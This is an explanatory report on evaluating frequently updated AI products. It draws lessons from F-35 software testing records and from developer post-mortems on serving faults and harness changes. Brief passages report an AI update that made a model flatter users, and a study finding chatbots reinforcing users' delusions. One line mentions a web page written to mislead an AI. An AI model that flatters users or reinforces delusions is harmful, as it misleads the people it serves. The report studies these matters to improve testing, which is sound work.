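# Evaluating AI systems that change with each update: lessons from military operational testing

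## How operational testing works, and why an update unsettles its results

In operational testing, the kind of people who will use a system try it under realistic conditions to find out whether it lets them do their job. Armed forces do this before they buy equipment in quantity. AI developers do something comparable when they evaluate a model before release, but they keep changing the product afterwards, often within weeks, so the evaluation soon describes a version nobody uses. Military testers faced the same problem when units began to receive software in instalments, and the US Department of Defense has published test rules and findings for decades.

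### What an operational test asks

Engineers do developmental testing earlier, while they are still building a system, to find out whether it meets its technical specification. Suppose an army orders a field radio that must reach ten kilometres and run for twelve hours on one battery. The radio does both on the test range, so it passes. But when a patrol takes it out at night, nobody can work the keypad in gloves, and changing channel takes so long that the soldiers use hand signals instead.

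The radio is invented, but the American system was a response to real failures. Congress set up an independent test office in 1983 after failures such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

The Department of Defense's current rules, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also called Instruction 5000.98, define operational testing as realistic testing of a system in the form that troops will receive, "under realistic combat conditions and using typical military users". Contractors' staff may take part only as far as they would in real operations. For example, a manufacturer's engineer cannot explain the screen to the operator during a test unless such an engineer will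 also deploy with the unit.

Testers look for answers to three questions:

- *Effectiveness*: how well can a unit equipped with the system carry out its missions? The judgement falls on the unit with its equipment, and not on the equipment alone.
- *Suitability*: can people keep the system in satisfactory use in the field? Reliability, maintenance and safety count here, and so do manuals, training and the design of the controls.
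- *Survivability*: can the system and its users come through an attack, including a cyberattack, and resume the mission?

For weapons, testers also assess lethality.

### Who runs the test, and what the report is for

The programme manager, who heads the programme office, is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the manager also brings testers and users together in a working group, budgets for the tests, and keeps a list of the faults found in testing. Each military department has its own operational test agency, which plans and runs the tests. The agency reports directly to the head of the service, so its testers do not work for the people responsible for delivering the system.

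The third party is the Pentagon test office, formally the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E. It chooses which programmes to oversee and puts them on an oversight list. The office must approve the test plan before any operational test of a listed programme can start. After the test, it analyses the data separately from the agency and writes its own report to the Secretary of Defense, Congress and the official who decides on the programme.

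The decision to produce or field a system usually depends on that report. A major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until the test office has submitted its report on the main operational test to the Secretary and the congressional defence committees. The report does not have to be favourable, so an official can still decide to buy a system that performed badly.

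### From one finished design to a stream of increments

This arrangement works best when the design has stopped changing, because the factory will then build what the testers examined. For hardware, the instruction still requires test articles to be made with the parts, tools and processes intended for full production. The programme must also report any major manufacturing change that might affect performance, so that the test office and the agency can judge whether it disrupts the test plan.

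For most of the department's history, programmes went through long, separate test phases, each starting only after the previous one had ended, according to DOT&E's June 2003 *Guidelines for Conducting Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) for Software-Intensive System Increments*. By then the department was already moving away from single finished designs and had adopted "evolutionary acquisition", in which a programme plans from the outset to build a system in several stages and can field each stage that improves on what troops already have.

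The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), a study that the acquisition and test offices requested, gives the reasons. Major systems often took a decade or longer to deliver. Requirements grew during that time, and the technology was often out of date by delivery. The services had long upgraded equipment in the field, but they often hadn't planned for the upgrades, which made redesign slow and expensive.

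The test office's 2003 guidelines set out how to test software delivered in increments, each a portion of the planned capability that is useful by itself. The first or "core" increment still went through a full operational test, and the result became the baseline for judging later ones. The amount of testing for each later increment depended on its risk, which combined how likely it was to fail and how much a failure would hurt the mission. For low-risk increments, the test office could delegate the testing and the fielding decision to the service.

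The guidelines left out software embedded in weapons, "pending further study", although combat aircraft such as the F-35 depend on it. They also assumed that every increment already in the field worked properly before a new one was added, and they treated missing regression tests as one of many risk factors.

Further guidelines, for information and business systems, followed in September 2010. Meanwhile, software developers had taken up agile methods, in which a small team plans, builds and tests a short piece of work and then begins the next. Acquisition rules did not include a separate pathway for software until October 2020. Programmes on this pathway must deliver a first increment within a year of receiving funds and new capabilities at least annually after that, and they are encouraged to deliver faster. The pathway has one route for applications on commercial hardware, and Department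 of Defense guidance describes another for embedded weapons software, which the 2003 guidelines did not cover.

The test office rewrote its rules on 9 December 2024, when it issued Instruction 5000.98 and a group of supporting manuals. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) absorbed and cancelled the 2010 guidelines, and it ties the schedule of testing to the schedule of releases. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) separately covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, although the instruction cites it as 5000.97. A companion for engineers, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), came out the following February.

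### The rules and the test office in late 2026

The December 2024 set still appears to be in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to April 2026, shows no later change to the instruction. The Department of Defense's catalogue of manuals, *DoD Issuances*, listed no amendments to the software or AI manual in spring 2025, and Washington Headquarters Services, which publishes the department's rules, listed none among its issuances from January to early May 2026.

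The Department of War, the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense, has issued new rules alongside the old ones. In February it added a manual, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). In July it issued *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), which replaced only its own predecessor.

A September instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" deals more directly with changing AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that teams must now record the AI models and versions they use to write or test software. Before deploying an AI-enabled capability, they must check that its performance benchmarks are good enough, and they must keep monitoring those benchmarks during operation. Harper does not mention the instruction replacing the test manuals.

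The office that applies the rules has changed far more than the rules have. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut civilian staff and drop any function that the law did not require, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites the audit.

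Three published counts of the oversight list differ, but all show a loss of between 90 and 99 programmes. The senator's letter reports a fall from 265 programmes to 173, POGO reports a fall from 251 to 152, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 90 programmes left a list of 173. Some left because they had ended or merged with others, and some because the office decided that they no longer needed oversight. Officials told the auditors that the loss of staff and expertise made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

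The public record has also become harder to reach. On 30 July 2026 the test office took down the links to 25 years of its annual reports, a step the department said was meant to strengthen operational security. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the objections from Congress. POGO found that the files themselves were still on the department's website in mid-August, and it has posted its own copies. The defence record therefore remains usable as evidence about how to test changing software, but it is a weaker guide to how much independent testing the Pentagon does today.

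### What an update does to a result

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and people use it through a product built around it. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training has set. The developer's instructions are text that the model receives before anything the user types. The harness is software that gives the model those instructions, a memory, and tools for tasks such as searching the web or editing a file. Serving software runs the weights on the developer's computers, and engineers may change it just to make answers faster or cheaper. A developer can change any of these parts without changing the others. An *update* is any change that can alter what users get, whether or not it involves retraining the model. A *configuration* is the exact combination of model, instructions, settings, tools and serving software that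 somebody tested.

Testers gave configuration A of a product 200 tasks, and it failed four. An update then replaced A with configuration B. The test result is good evidence about B if the update doesn't affect how the product handles those tasks, and poor evidence if it does. Until somebody finds out which is the case, B's failure rate is unknown. B may well be better, as its developer probably intended, but the old test can't establish that. Readers also can't tell from the old result alone whether it still applies.

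An update can make test results lose their value in two ways. It may change something the test measured. For example, a developer shortens the instructions to save money, and the assistant stops asking for confirmation before it deletes a file. Or the update may add something the test did not cover. If B can browse the web and A could not, the old figures may still hold for questions answered without browsing, but they don't show what B does with a web page written to mislead it.

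A *regression* occurs when something that worked in the previous version fails or works less well after an update, as with the missing confirmation in the first case. A *regression test* is a test repeated after an update to check that earlier functions still work. The Department of Defense software manual assigns regression testing to the developer, with support from the operational testers, to protect "previously completed capabilities". The misleading web page needs a new test because the earlier version could not browse the web.

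The Department of Defense instruction requires agencies that want to reuse data from earlier tests to have a procedure for reviewing any data that later changes to the system's hardware or software may have inadvertently affected. Such changes can invalidate even data that was collected correctly. The instruction also provides for follow-on operational testing once a system is in service, to evaluate the effects of modifications, new missions or new threats, and calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of software-intensive and AI-enabled systems. Programme managers must agree with the test agencies in advance on what will trigger a fresh evaluation, such as the passage of time or a substantial change in how the system is used.

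## What test records show about military software released in frequent versions

The F-35 is a fighter aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds in three variants for the US Air Force, Marine Corps and Navy. In 2018 the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft, began planning for a software release every six months. The Pentagon test office has reported on the results each year since. Its F-35 chapters name individual software versions and date many of them, so readers can follow what happened to working functions as developers changed the software around them.

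### The six-month plan

The F-35 programme still had 941 open deficiencies, or faults that had been reported but not resolved, when the aircraft's main development phase ended in April 2018, according to the DOT&E report for fiscal 2020. Of these, 102 were in Category I, the most severe class. Category I has two grades, according to Defense News' *Full weapons tester report highlights F-35 availability, software problems* (2022). Grade 1A faults put the pilot's life or the aircraft at risk, and grade 1B faults can stop a unit from completing its mission.

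The programme office called its new process Continuous Capability Development and Delivery. It was supposed to fix the old faults while adding the features of the Block 4 modernisation plan. According to a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the goal was to modernise continuously, in smaller increments and on a faster timetable.

The test office, DOT&E, had doubts before the first release. In its last report before the change, it judged the original schedule unworkable because it allowed too few test resources in the time available. A year later, DOT&E rated the schedule high risk because each six-month release was planned to include so much new capability. FlightGlobal's *DOT&E delivers another scathing report on F-35* recounts that the office compared the F-35 with the F/A-18, which had historically taken two years to field a new increment, and the F-22, which had taken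 three.

DOT&E's fiscal 2019 report described how a cycle was meant to run. Developmental and operational testers would fly the new software together, then deliver a joint assessment seven days after the last flight, well before either group could fully analyse the data. The programme would then finish everything else the aircraft needed, including mission-planning software, maintenance software, training simulators and mission data, the files that help the sensors search for and identify threats. It would deliver all of this to squadrons in one package with the flight software.

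Testers had not examined those later parts during the flight-test period. A year later, DOT&E reported that the final packages got little or no testing before fielding. Squadrons therefore received a different configuration from the one tested, even when the flight software was the same.

### What broke between 2019 and 2022

By November 2019 the programme had tried to field three versions under the new process. It failed to deliver some planned functions, and its changes damaged others that had been working. DOT&E said this happened because the aircraft's computers, software, weapons and mission data are closely integrated, so a change that adds a feature or fixes a fault can disrupt another part of the system. It also said that the six-month cycle left too little time for adequate regression testing, and that significant problems were appearing in the field as a result.

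The next year's report describes the testing of one version, 30R04. The programme labels its development versions with an R and the releases that squadrons receive with a P, so 30R04 becomes 30P04 in service. The programme planned four iterations of 30R04 but needed 12. After six months and four builds it fielded an early release, and combat units found multiple problems. Developers then put fixes for 19 deficiencies and 37 further anomalies into a new build, which squadrons received in July 2020 instead of March. Operational testers kept flying that release after it entered service and found two more Category I deficiencies and six less serious ones.

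Version 30R05 never reached squadrons. By October 2020 the programme had produced seven iterations instead of four, and significant faults remained. The programme and the services decided to skip it and move on to 30R06. According to DOT&E, the delays to these two versions also pushed a new bomb and a new air-to-air missile from 30R06 to later software.

DOT&E called the six-month timeline unsustainable in its fiscal 2021 chapter, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. By then the programme office was lengthening the cycle to a year, starting with version 30R08. The chapter also has the most direct evidence about regression testing. The programme had not given its developmental testers enough money to test new software adequately, analyse the data or run comprehensive regression tests. It often cut developmental testing short, and operational testers were still testing the software when squadrons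 began to receive it.

A version of that year's report that the test office had kept from the public includes details of one regression. Functions that supported the AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, had worked in an earlier software version but broke when developers tried to add capabilities for a different weapon, Defense News reported.

The pattern continued in fiscal 2022, when DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reported that the new deficiencies included some in "previously functioning capabilities that no longer work". DOT&E also objected to the programme calling its method agile. It said that good commercial practice requires a clear statement of what each minimum release must do, focused testing, a thorough description of how the product performs, and delivery of everything specified. It found that the programme did none of these reliably.

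A running count of open deficiencies gives a more mixed picture.

| Date | Open deficiencies | Category I |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 941 | 102 |
| November 2019 | 873 | 13 |
| October 2020 | 871 | 10 |
| September 2021 | 845 | 6 |
| March 2022 | 873 | 5 |

The total number of open deficiencies hardly changed after 2019, but the number in the most severe class fell by about 95 per cent in four years. The totals don't show how much of that fall came from repairs and how much from changes of grade, nor do they show the high turnover. DOT&E stated that 66 per cent of the deficiencies open in November 2019 dated from before April 2018. That is about 576, so roughly 365 of the original 941 had left the list and nearly 300 newer ones had joined it. Many of the newer ones may have been faults in new features rather than regressions, so the count can't measure how often updates broke features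 that had worked.

### Version 30R08 and the order to stop testing

Version 30R08 made its first developmental test flight in December 2021, and the programme planned to field it in March 2023. In February 2024 the operational test team, which by then included British and Australian testers, halted its tests of the software.

Janes (2025) attributes that order to four Category I deficiencies, but the primary source, DOT&E's fiscal 2024 chapter *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, states that the team cited "two critical Category I deficiencies" and poor overall stability. The chapter gives the number four in a separate passage, for deficiencies the team reported from March through May 2024. Those reports came after the order, so two is the right figure. DOT&E did not state whether the two February deficiencies were among those four.

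Limited testing resumed in October 2024, when the team completed one bomb-dropping event. For most of the following year, the operational testers flew interim builds to help the developers find and describe faults. They did not begin full operational testing of 30R08 until September 2025, during a large exercise.

DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), lists 17 deficiency reports that testers wrote against 30R08, six of them Category I. Many of the 17 concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. The programme fielded no new combat capability that year, though testers found the latest build more stable than earlier ones.

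The same chapter compares the last three versions. Adding the two earlier ones from the fiscal 2020 report gives a longer view:

| Version | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | Months from first test flight to fielding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R04 | 4 | 12 | about 13 | Fielded July 2020 |
| 30R05 | 4 | at least 7 | none | Never fielded |
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 | Fielded September 2021, five months late, with all planned capabilities |
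| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 | Fielded on time in May 2022, without some planned capabilities |
| 30R08 | 3 | at least 13 | more than 45 | Due March 2023, not fielded by the end of September 2025 |

Every version needed more iterations than the programme had planned. An agile team expects to iterate, so a high number is not a failure in itself, and the excess over the plan is partly due to poor forecasting. The results did not get steadily worse, since the two versions after 30R05 took fewer iterations than 30R04, and 30R08 was the outlier in time to fielding. Time to fielding alone is also a poor guide to quality. 30R06 and 30R07 both took 13 months, but one arrived late and complete, and the other arrived on time with parts missing.

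### Two types of hardware at once

While 30R08 was in testing, the programme was replacing the aircraft's main computers, memory and cockpit displays, known as Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2), with newer equipment called TR-3. TR-2 aircraft run the 30-series software and TR-3 aircraft run a 40 series.

The new series first had to reproduce the old one's functions on the new computers. Under the original plan, 40R01 would carry over the functions of 30R07, and 40R02 would add those of 30R08. Any delay to 30R08 could therefore also delay the new series.

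The mission software did not work satisfactorily when its existing functions were moved to the new hardware, and the services refused to accept TR-3 aircraft from July 2023 until July 2024, according to DOT&E. Lockheed Martin kept building the aircraft and put them in storage, reportedly as many as 110, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026).

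The F-35 programme made the software stable by switching off combat functions that were already in use on older TR-2 aircraft. The services agreed to accept the new aircraft in that state and use them for training. They had received 158 by the end of September 2025, and DOT&E counted none of them as capable of combat. An AI developer who moves a model to new serving software also intends to keep its behaviour the same, but the F-35 is a reminder that such an update still needs regression tests.

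Running both series at once also took resources that 30R08 needed. DOT&E reported that in late 2020 and 2021 the programme stopped some development work to pay for cost overruns on TR-3. Most of the developmental test aircraft then moved to the new hardware, so operational testers had to do much of the remaining developmental flying for 30R08. By fiscal 2024 DOT&E had concluded that the programme could not fix the old series and develop the new one at the same time.

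Overlapping software versions were a problem even before the new computers arrived. In September 2019 the programme was supporting six software versions for 430 aircraft in three hardware configurations, and TR-3 was due to add a fourth. Dates in the test office's reports show that each version from 30R05 to 30R08 began flight tests before the programme had finished with the previous one. Version 30R07, for instance, first flew in April 2021, five months before squadrons received 30R06. Developers were adding to a version whose faults were still being found, and fixing one version could mean work on the next as well.

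The test office's 2003 guidelines assumed, for other software, that earlier increments worked before a new one arrived. The F-35 programme thus never met this condition.

### Replies from the programme office and Lockheed Martin

The programme office has disputed the test office's emphasis more than its facts. Laura Seal, a spokeswoman, told Defense News in March 2022 that the new process had delivered many capabilities and improvements, and that the office had used feedback from testers and customers to improve how it delivers software. She said that most new deficiency reports came from newly added capabilities and that the office had closed 171 reports in 2021. She also said that military users had judged the workarounds for the remaining faults acceptable, and that they decided for themselves whether to take each release.

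In its reply, printed in DOT&E's *Service Secretary Comments* (2022), the Navy Department counted seven significant releases. Together they contained 15 of the 39 Block 4 capabilities planned for TR-2 aircraft, including a system to prevent collisions with the ground. Readers of the annual chapters alone could miss these additions. However, the additions do not refute the finding about regressions, because a release can add a useful weapon and also make the software handle another one worse.

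Lockheed Martin called the fiscal 2024 report dated. A spokesperson said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* that 98 per cent of the TR-3 capability was in flight testing. The company also planned to invest $350 million over five years, partly in its development, integration and test laboratories, to find defects earlier. Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, who ran the programme office, said it was working to deliver TR-3 combat capability in 2025. None of the aircraft delivered by the end of September 2025 had that capability.

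Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’* quotes a further complaint from the programme office, apparently about the same report, that the testers had highlighted shortcomings "without adequately addressing the corrective actions" the office had taken. That is a fair objection to a summary of faults, but in these published replies neither the programme office nor the company disputed the number of iterations, the release dates or the finding that previously working functions had failed.

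### Why working functions kept failing

The new hardware, TR-3, can't have started the trouble, because the test office was already reporting damaged functions in fiscal 2019. Developmental flights with TR-3 began only in January 2023, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023. Versions 30R04 and 30R05 had serious problems on the older computers. TR-3 is a better explanation for why 30R08 took so much longer than its predecessors, since the new hardware drew away money and test aircraft during those years.

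A shortage of test aircraft delays the discovery of software faults but does not cause them. It clearly delayed the testing of 30R08 in 2023. DOT&E approved only four weapons events that February, because aircraft lacked modifications and recording instruments and the software was not final. Over the year to September, on average, only 9 per cent of the operational test fleet could fly every assigned mission. Testers need eight fully capable aircraft for their full trials, which in practice means planning and paying for 12. The simulator that might have handled some of the testing was years late. By October 2023 readiness had improved enough for DOT&E to approve 15 more events, but faults in the software halted the tests four months later.

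The programme may simply have tried to put too much into each release. The test office predicted trouble for this reason before the results came in, which gives the explanation some weight. But 30R07 dropped some of its planned capabilities and still needed eight iterations instead of three. Lengthening the cycle didn't visibly help either, since 30R08 was the first version on the one-year schedule and did worst. However, the computers changed at the same time as the schedule, so 30R08 isn't a clean test of whether a longer cycle helps.

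Weak regression testing is the explanation with the most direct support. The office reported too little time for it in fiscal 2019 and too little money for it in fiscal 2021, and testers kept finding that old functions had failed. Lockheed Martin's laboratories could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or the number and complexity of targets, so the programme had to look for many faults in flight. DOT&E (2024) called the result "fly-fix-fly" in its February assessment of Block 4. The programme had expected simulation to replace some flight testing, but it added no significant simulation facilities. Lockheed Martin later decided to spend money on its laboratories, which suggests that it also saw a weakness there.

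A lack of regression tests affects who discovers a software fault and when, but it doesn't cause the fault. Most likely, the aircraft's tightly connected systems made regressions common, and limited regression testing let them reach operational testers and squadrons. The shortage of aircraft and the second hardware type then made each regression slower to find and fix. The public record doesn't show how much each factor contributed, because the test office has not published how many changes went into each version or how many regression tests the developers ran.

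DOT&E's February 2024 assessment also claimed that trying to release software every six months had delayed new capabilities, compared with the programme's original schedules. Those were only planned dates, though, and a slower process might have missed them too.

### Releases that went better

Some F-35 software did reach users after useful testing, and version 30R06 is the best example among the flight software. The February 2024 assessment describes operational tests from April to August 2021, and the programme fielded the version that September with everything it had planned. Testers used weapons events as regression tests, to check whether older weapons still worked as well with the new software. In one, four F-35As each dropped a laser-guided bomb on a fixed target, and all went well. By contrast, testing of 30R07 finished in June 2022, a month after squadrons began receiving it.

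Both versions had faults. Across the two, the testers reported deficiencies in communications, weapons, radar and the pilot's controls. Their combat trials could detect only large changes in performance. For 30R07 they flew three or four missions in each of four roles, according to DOT&E, and the test team had not designed the trials to support statistical comparisons.

The programme added automatic ground collision avoidance in an early release, version 30R03. It fielded the feature on the F-35A and F-35B after finishing tests on both. DOT&E recorded that the programme held the feature back from the Navy's F-35C because tests on that variant were incomplete.

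The programme also planned quarterly updates for the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), the ground software that squadrons use to plan maintenance, order parts and prepare flights. The programme could not keep to that schedule, and each late release delayed the ones after it. Some of the delay came from the pandemic and some from work to make the software more stable. In fiscal 2020, users told testers that the latest version was more stable and easier to use.

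In 2021 flight testing found problems in the second quarterly update early enough for the programme to hold it back. The programme then loaded the update at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada for an operational assessment before release to the rest of the fleet. The evidence of success is thin, though. DOT&E noted that apart from cybersecurity work there was no formal operational test of ALIS that year, so the favourable findings rest mainly on what users reported.

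The programme has since returned to larger updates. In June 2024 it began installing a big ALIS update, which it expected to take more than a year to reach every unit. It plans to return to frequent releases for the successor system, with a new version every six months, each taking 18 months to develop. About three versions will therefore be in development at any one time, the same kind of overlap that caused problems in the flight software.

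### The limits of records written by testers

The test office exists to find shortcomings before troops depend on a system, and its annual chapters summarize what it found, so they are likely to give more space to faults than to routine success. They include good news, such as the more stable builds of 30R08 and ALIS, but usually in a single sentence.

The number of reported faults also depends on how hard people look. The 17 reports of fiscal 2025 came from a year when operational testers were flying unfinished builds to find problems. No squadron had yet received the software, so testing caught these regressions before they reached users. The problems that combat units found in the early release of 30R04 are more serious evidence against the process, because they had already reached users. The office said that "many of" the 17 reports concerned functions that had worked before, which is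 too vague to calculate a rate.

The office used the same phrase a year earlier about just four deficiencies. In its fiscal 2019, 2020 and 2021 reports, it also used almost the same words to report that changes introduced stability problems and damaged other functions. Each report draws on another year of testing, but the repeated statements are not necessarily separate discoveries.

Other parts of the record may understate the problems. For example, pilots seldom log the resets they perform when mission systems fail in flight, so the reliability figures leave out most of those failures.

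The decisions of the programme and the services are the best check on the test office's findings. Together they withheld 30R05, the services refused new aircraft for a year, and the programme office judged 40R01 and 40R02 unsuitable for operational testing. These decisions were costly or embarrassing, and the people who made them had strong reasons to want the releases to succeed. The decisions therefore confirm that the software was in poor condition, though only the testers' reports establish how often old functions broke.

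The F-35 is one troubled fighter, so its record can't show how often frequent releases go wrong in general. Its software is unusually interdependent, the programme changed the aircraft's computers midway, and a test flight costs far more than a test run on a server. The comparison with the F/A-18 and F-22 covers only the interval between increments, so it doesn't show that those aircraft had fewer regressions.

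Public evidence on the F-35 has also become patchier. The test office first split its annual report into public and restricted versions for fiscal 2021, and the AIM-120 case is known because the watchdog POGO obtained the restricted one. POGO's *F-35 Program Stagnated in 2021* called the concealment unprecedented, while the Navy welcomed the split as protection against disclosing sensitive information to adversaries. GAO's annual review of the F-35 is normally a second public source, but in 2026 the Pentagon ruled that none of it could be published, according to South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026). The defence committees in Congress received the review, dated 25 June, but the public can see only its title.

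## Finding out and recording what an AI update has changed

An evaluator of an updated AI product first has to find out how it differs from the version last tested. F-35 testers at least knew which software version each aircraft was running. An outside tester of a commercial model usually has only a product name, sometimes a dated version name, and whatever the developer has announced.

### What an outsider can see in each layer

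Most outside testers use a model's API, which lets other programs send it text and collect its answers. Each request names a model. Some names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, are fixed to a single version, and others are aliases, which the developer redirects to newer versions over time. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) read the public documentation and contracts of five developers and one hosting company. Four of the six companies described aliases in their documentation, and four offered fixed names.

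An outsider can't inspect a closed model's weights, so a fixed name is the best available evidence that the weights haven't changed. Even a name that looks specific can later refer to a different model. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. Google recorded the switch in its changelog, but the model's responses gave no sign of it.

Post-training is the later stage of training, when a developer shapes the model's tone, what it refuses and how closely it follows instructions. It also alters the weights, so from outside a new round looks like any other change in the answers. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, was a post-training change.

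Testers who call a model through the API normally don't get the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the developer gives the model in its own product. They can test the same model every day and miss a rewritten prompt in the app. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions in 2025 when the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

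Reasoning settings control how much a model reasons before it answers. An API user can often choose the setting, and an app may display a label such as "high" or "medium". Nobody can tell from the label alone how much reasoning the developer currently allots to it.

An app often shows which tools the model has called, but seldom shows which earlier parts of the conversation the harness has kept or dropped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained on Reddit that it handed some tasks to a smaller, cheaper model, a switch visible only in detailed logs.

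Filters are programs, separate from the model, that block some requests or answers. A tester who sees a refusal often can't tell whether the filter or the model produced it. When Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026, it kept the same weights and added a new safety filter. In that case, it documented the change and its date.

Serving software is the hardest layer to observe. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model, but Facchini found no dates for those changes. Anthropic made the firmest promise about fixed versions, but it excludes infrastructure, routing, filters and default settings. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice of a withdrawal, OpenAI and Mistral gave three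 months instead of the promised six.

An app adds so much to the model that a test through the API may not show how the app behaves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, on delusional, conspiratorial or pseudo-scientific themes. They ran the conversations on the ChatGPT website and through the API model names that OpenAI provides for reproducing the website's behaviour. With ChatGPT-4o, harmful behaviour such as flattery and the reinforcement of delusions was nearly twice as intense through the API. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and the behaviour was more intense on the website, so testers can't apply a single correction to API results.

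### Three serving faults in August and September 2025

Developers can see far more than outsiders, but they also lose track of what has changed. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of this. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, announced on 17 September 2025, covers three overlapping faults in the company's serving software.

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and sends each request to one of many servers. On 5 August it mistakenly began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first the error affected only 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

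About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The system tended to send follow-up messages to the same place, so some users got poor answers repeatedly. The problem was much rarer on other companies' clouds, affecting at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004 per cent of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and the rollout to its own platforms and Google's finished on 16 September.

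On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to a token (a word or piece of a word) that should almost never have appeared. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until engineers rolled the change back on 2 September.

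The third fault dates from the same deployment period and was the hardest to trace. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates for each token quickly. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong candidates, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 hid the bug until August, when they removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, thought it had probably also affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, and began rolling back the code on 4 September.

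Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a first release to a small group of users. These evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score can stay steady while individual answers get worse. Anthropic also admitted to relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

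Customers learned about the faults slowly. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on its status page, described two faults on 9 September, 35 days after the first began. The post-mortem listed three, and the two accounts differ by a day on when one fault started and ended. An outside team that evaluated Sonnet 4 in the last week of August could not have known whether its requests had reached a faulty server.

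Anthropic committed to writing evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, running them continuously on the live service, and building better tools for investigating users' reports. It also switched to the exact method of choosing tokens, although it is slightly less efficient.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product around the model. None of them altered a model's weights or the API, so someone testing through the API would have found nothing wrong.

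On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users then reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April it reversed the decision.

On 26 March it shipped a change meant to make sessions quicker to resume after they had been idle for more than an hour. The harness was supposed to discard the model's earlier reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug made it discard that reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found the model forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

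On 16 April, alongside the new model Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The instruction, combined with other prompt changes, made coding worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but the company accepted the loss in return for speed, misjudging what users wanted. InfoQ's conclusion that internal evaluations had failed to catch any of the three is therefore not quite right about the first.

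The other two changes did get past the tests. Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions run from the command line. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but the developer Simon Willison had 11 open when commenting on the post-mortem in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), and estimated spending more time in such sessions than in new ones.

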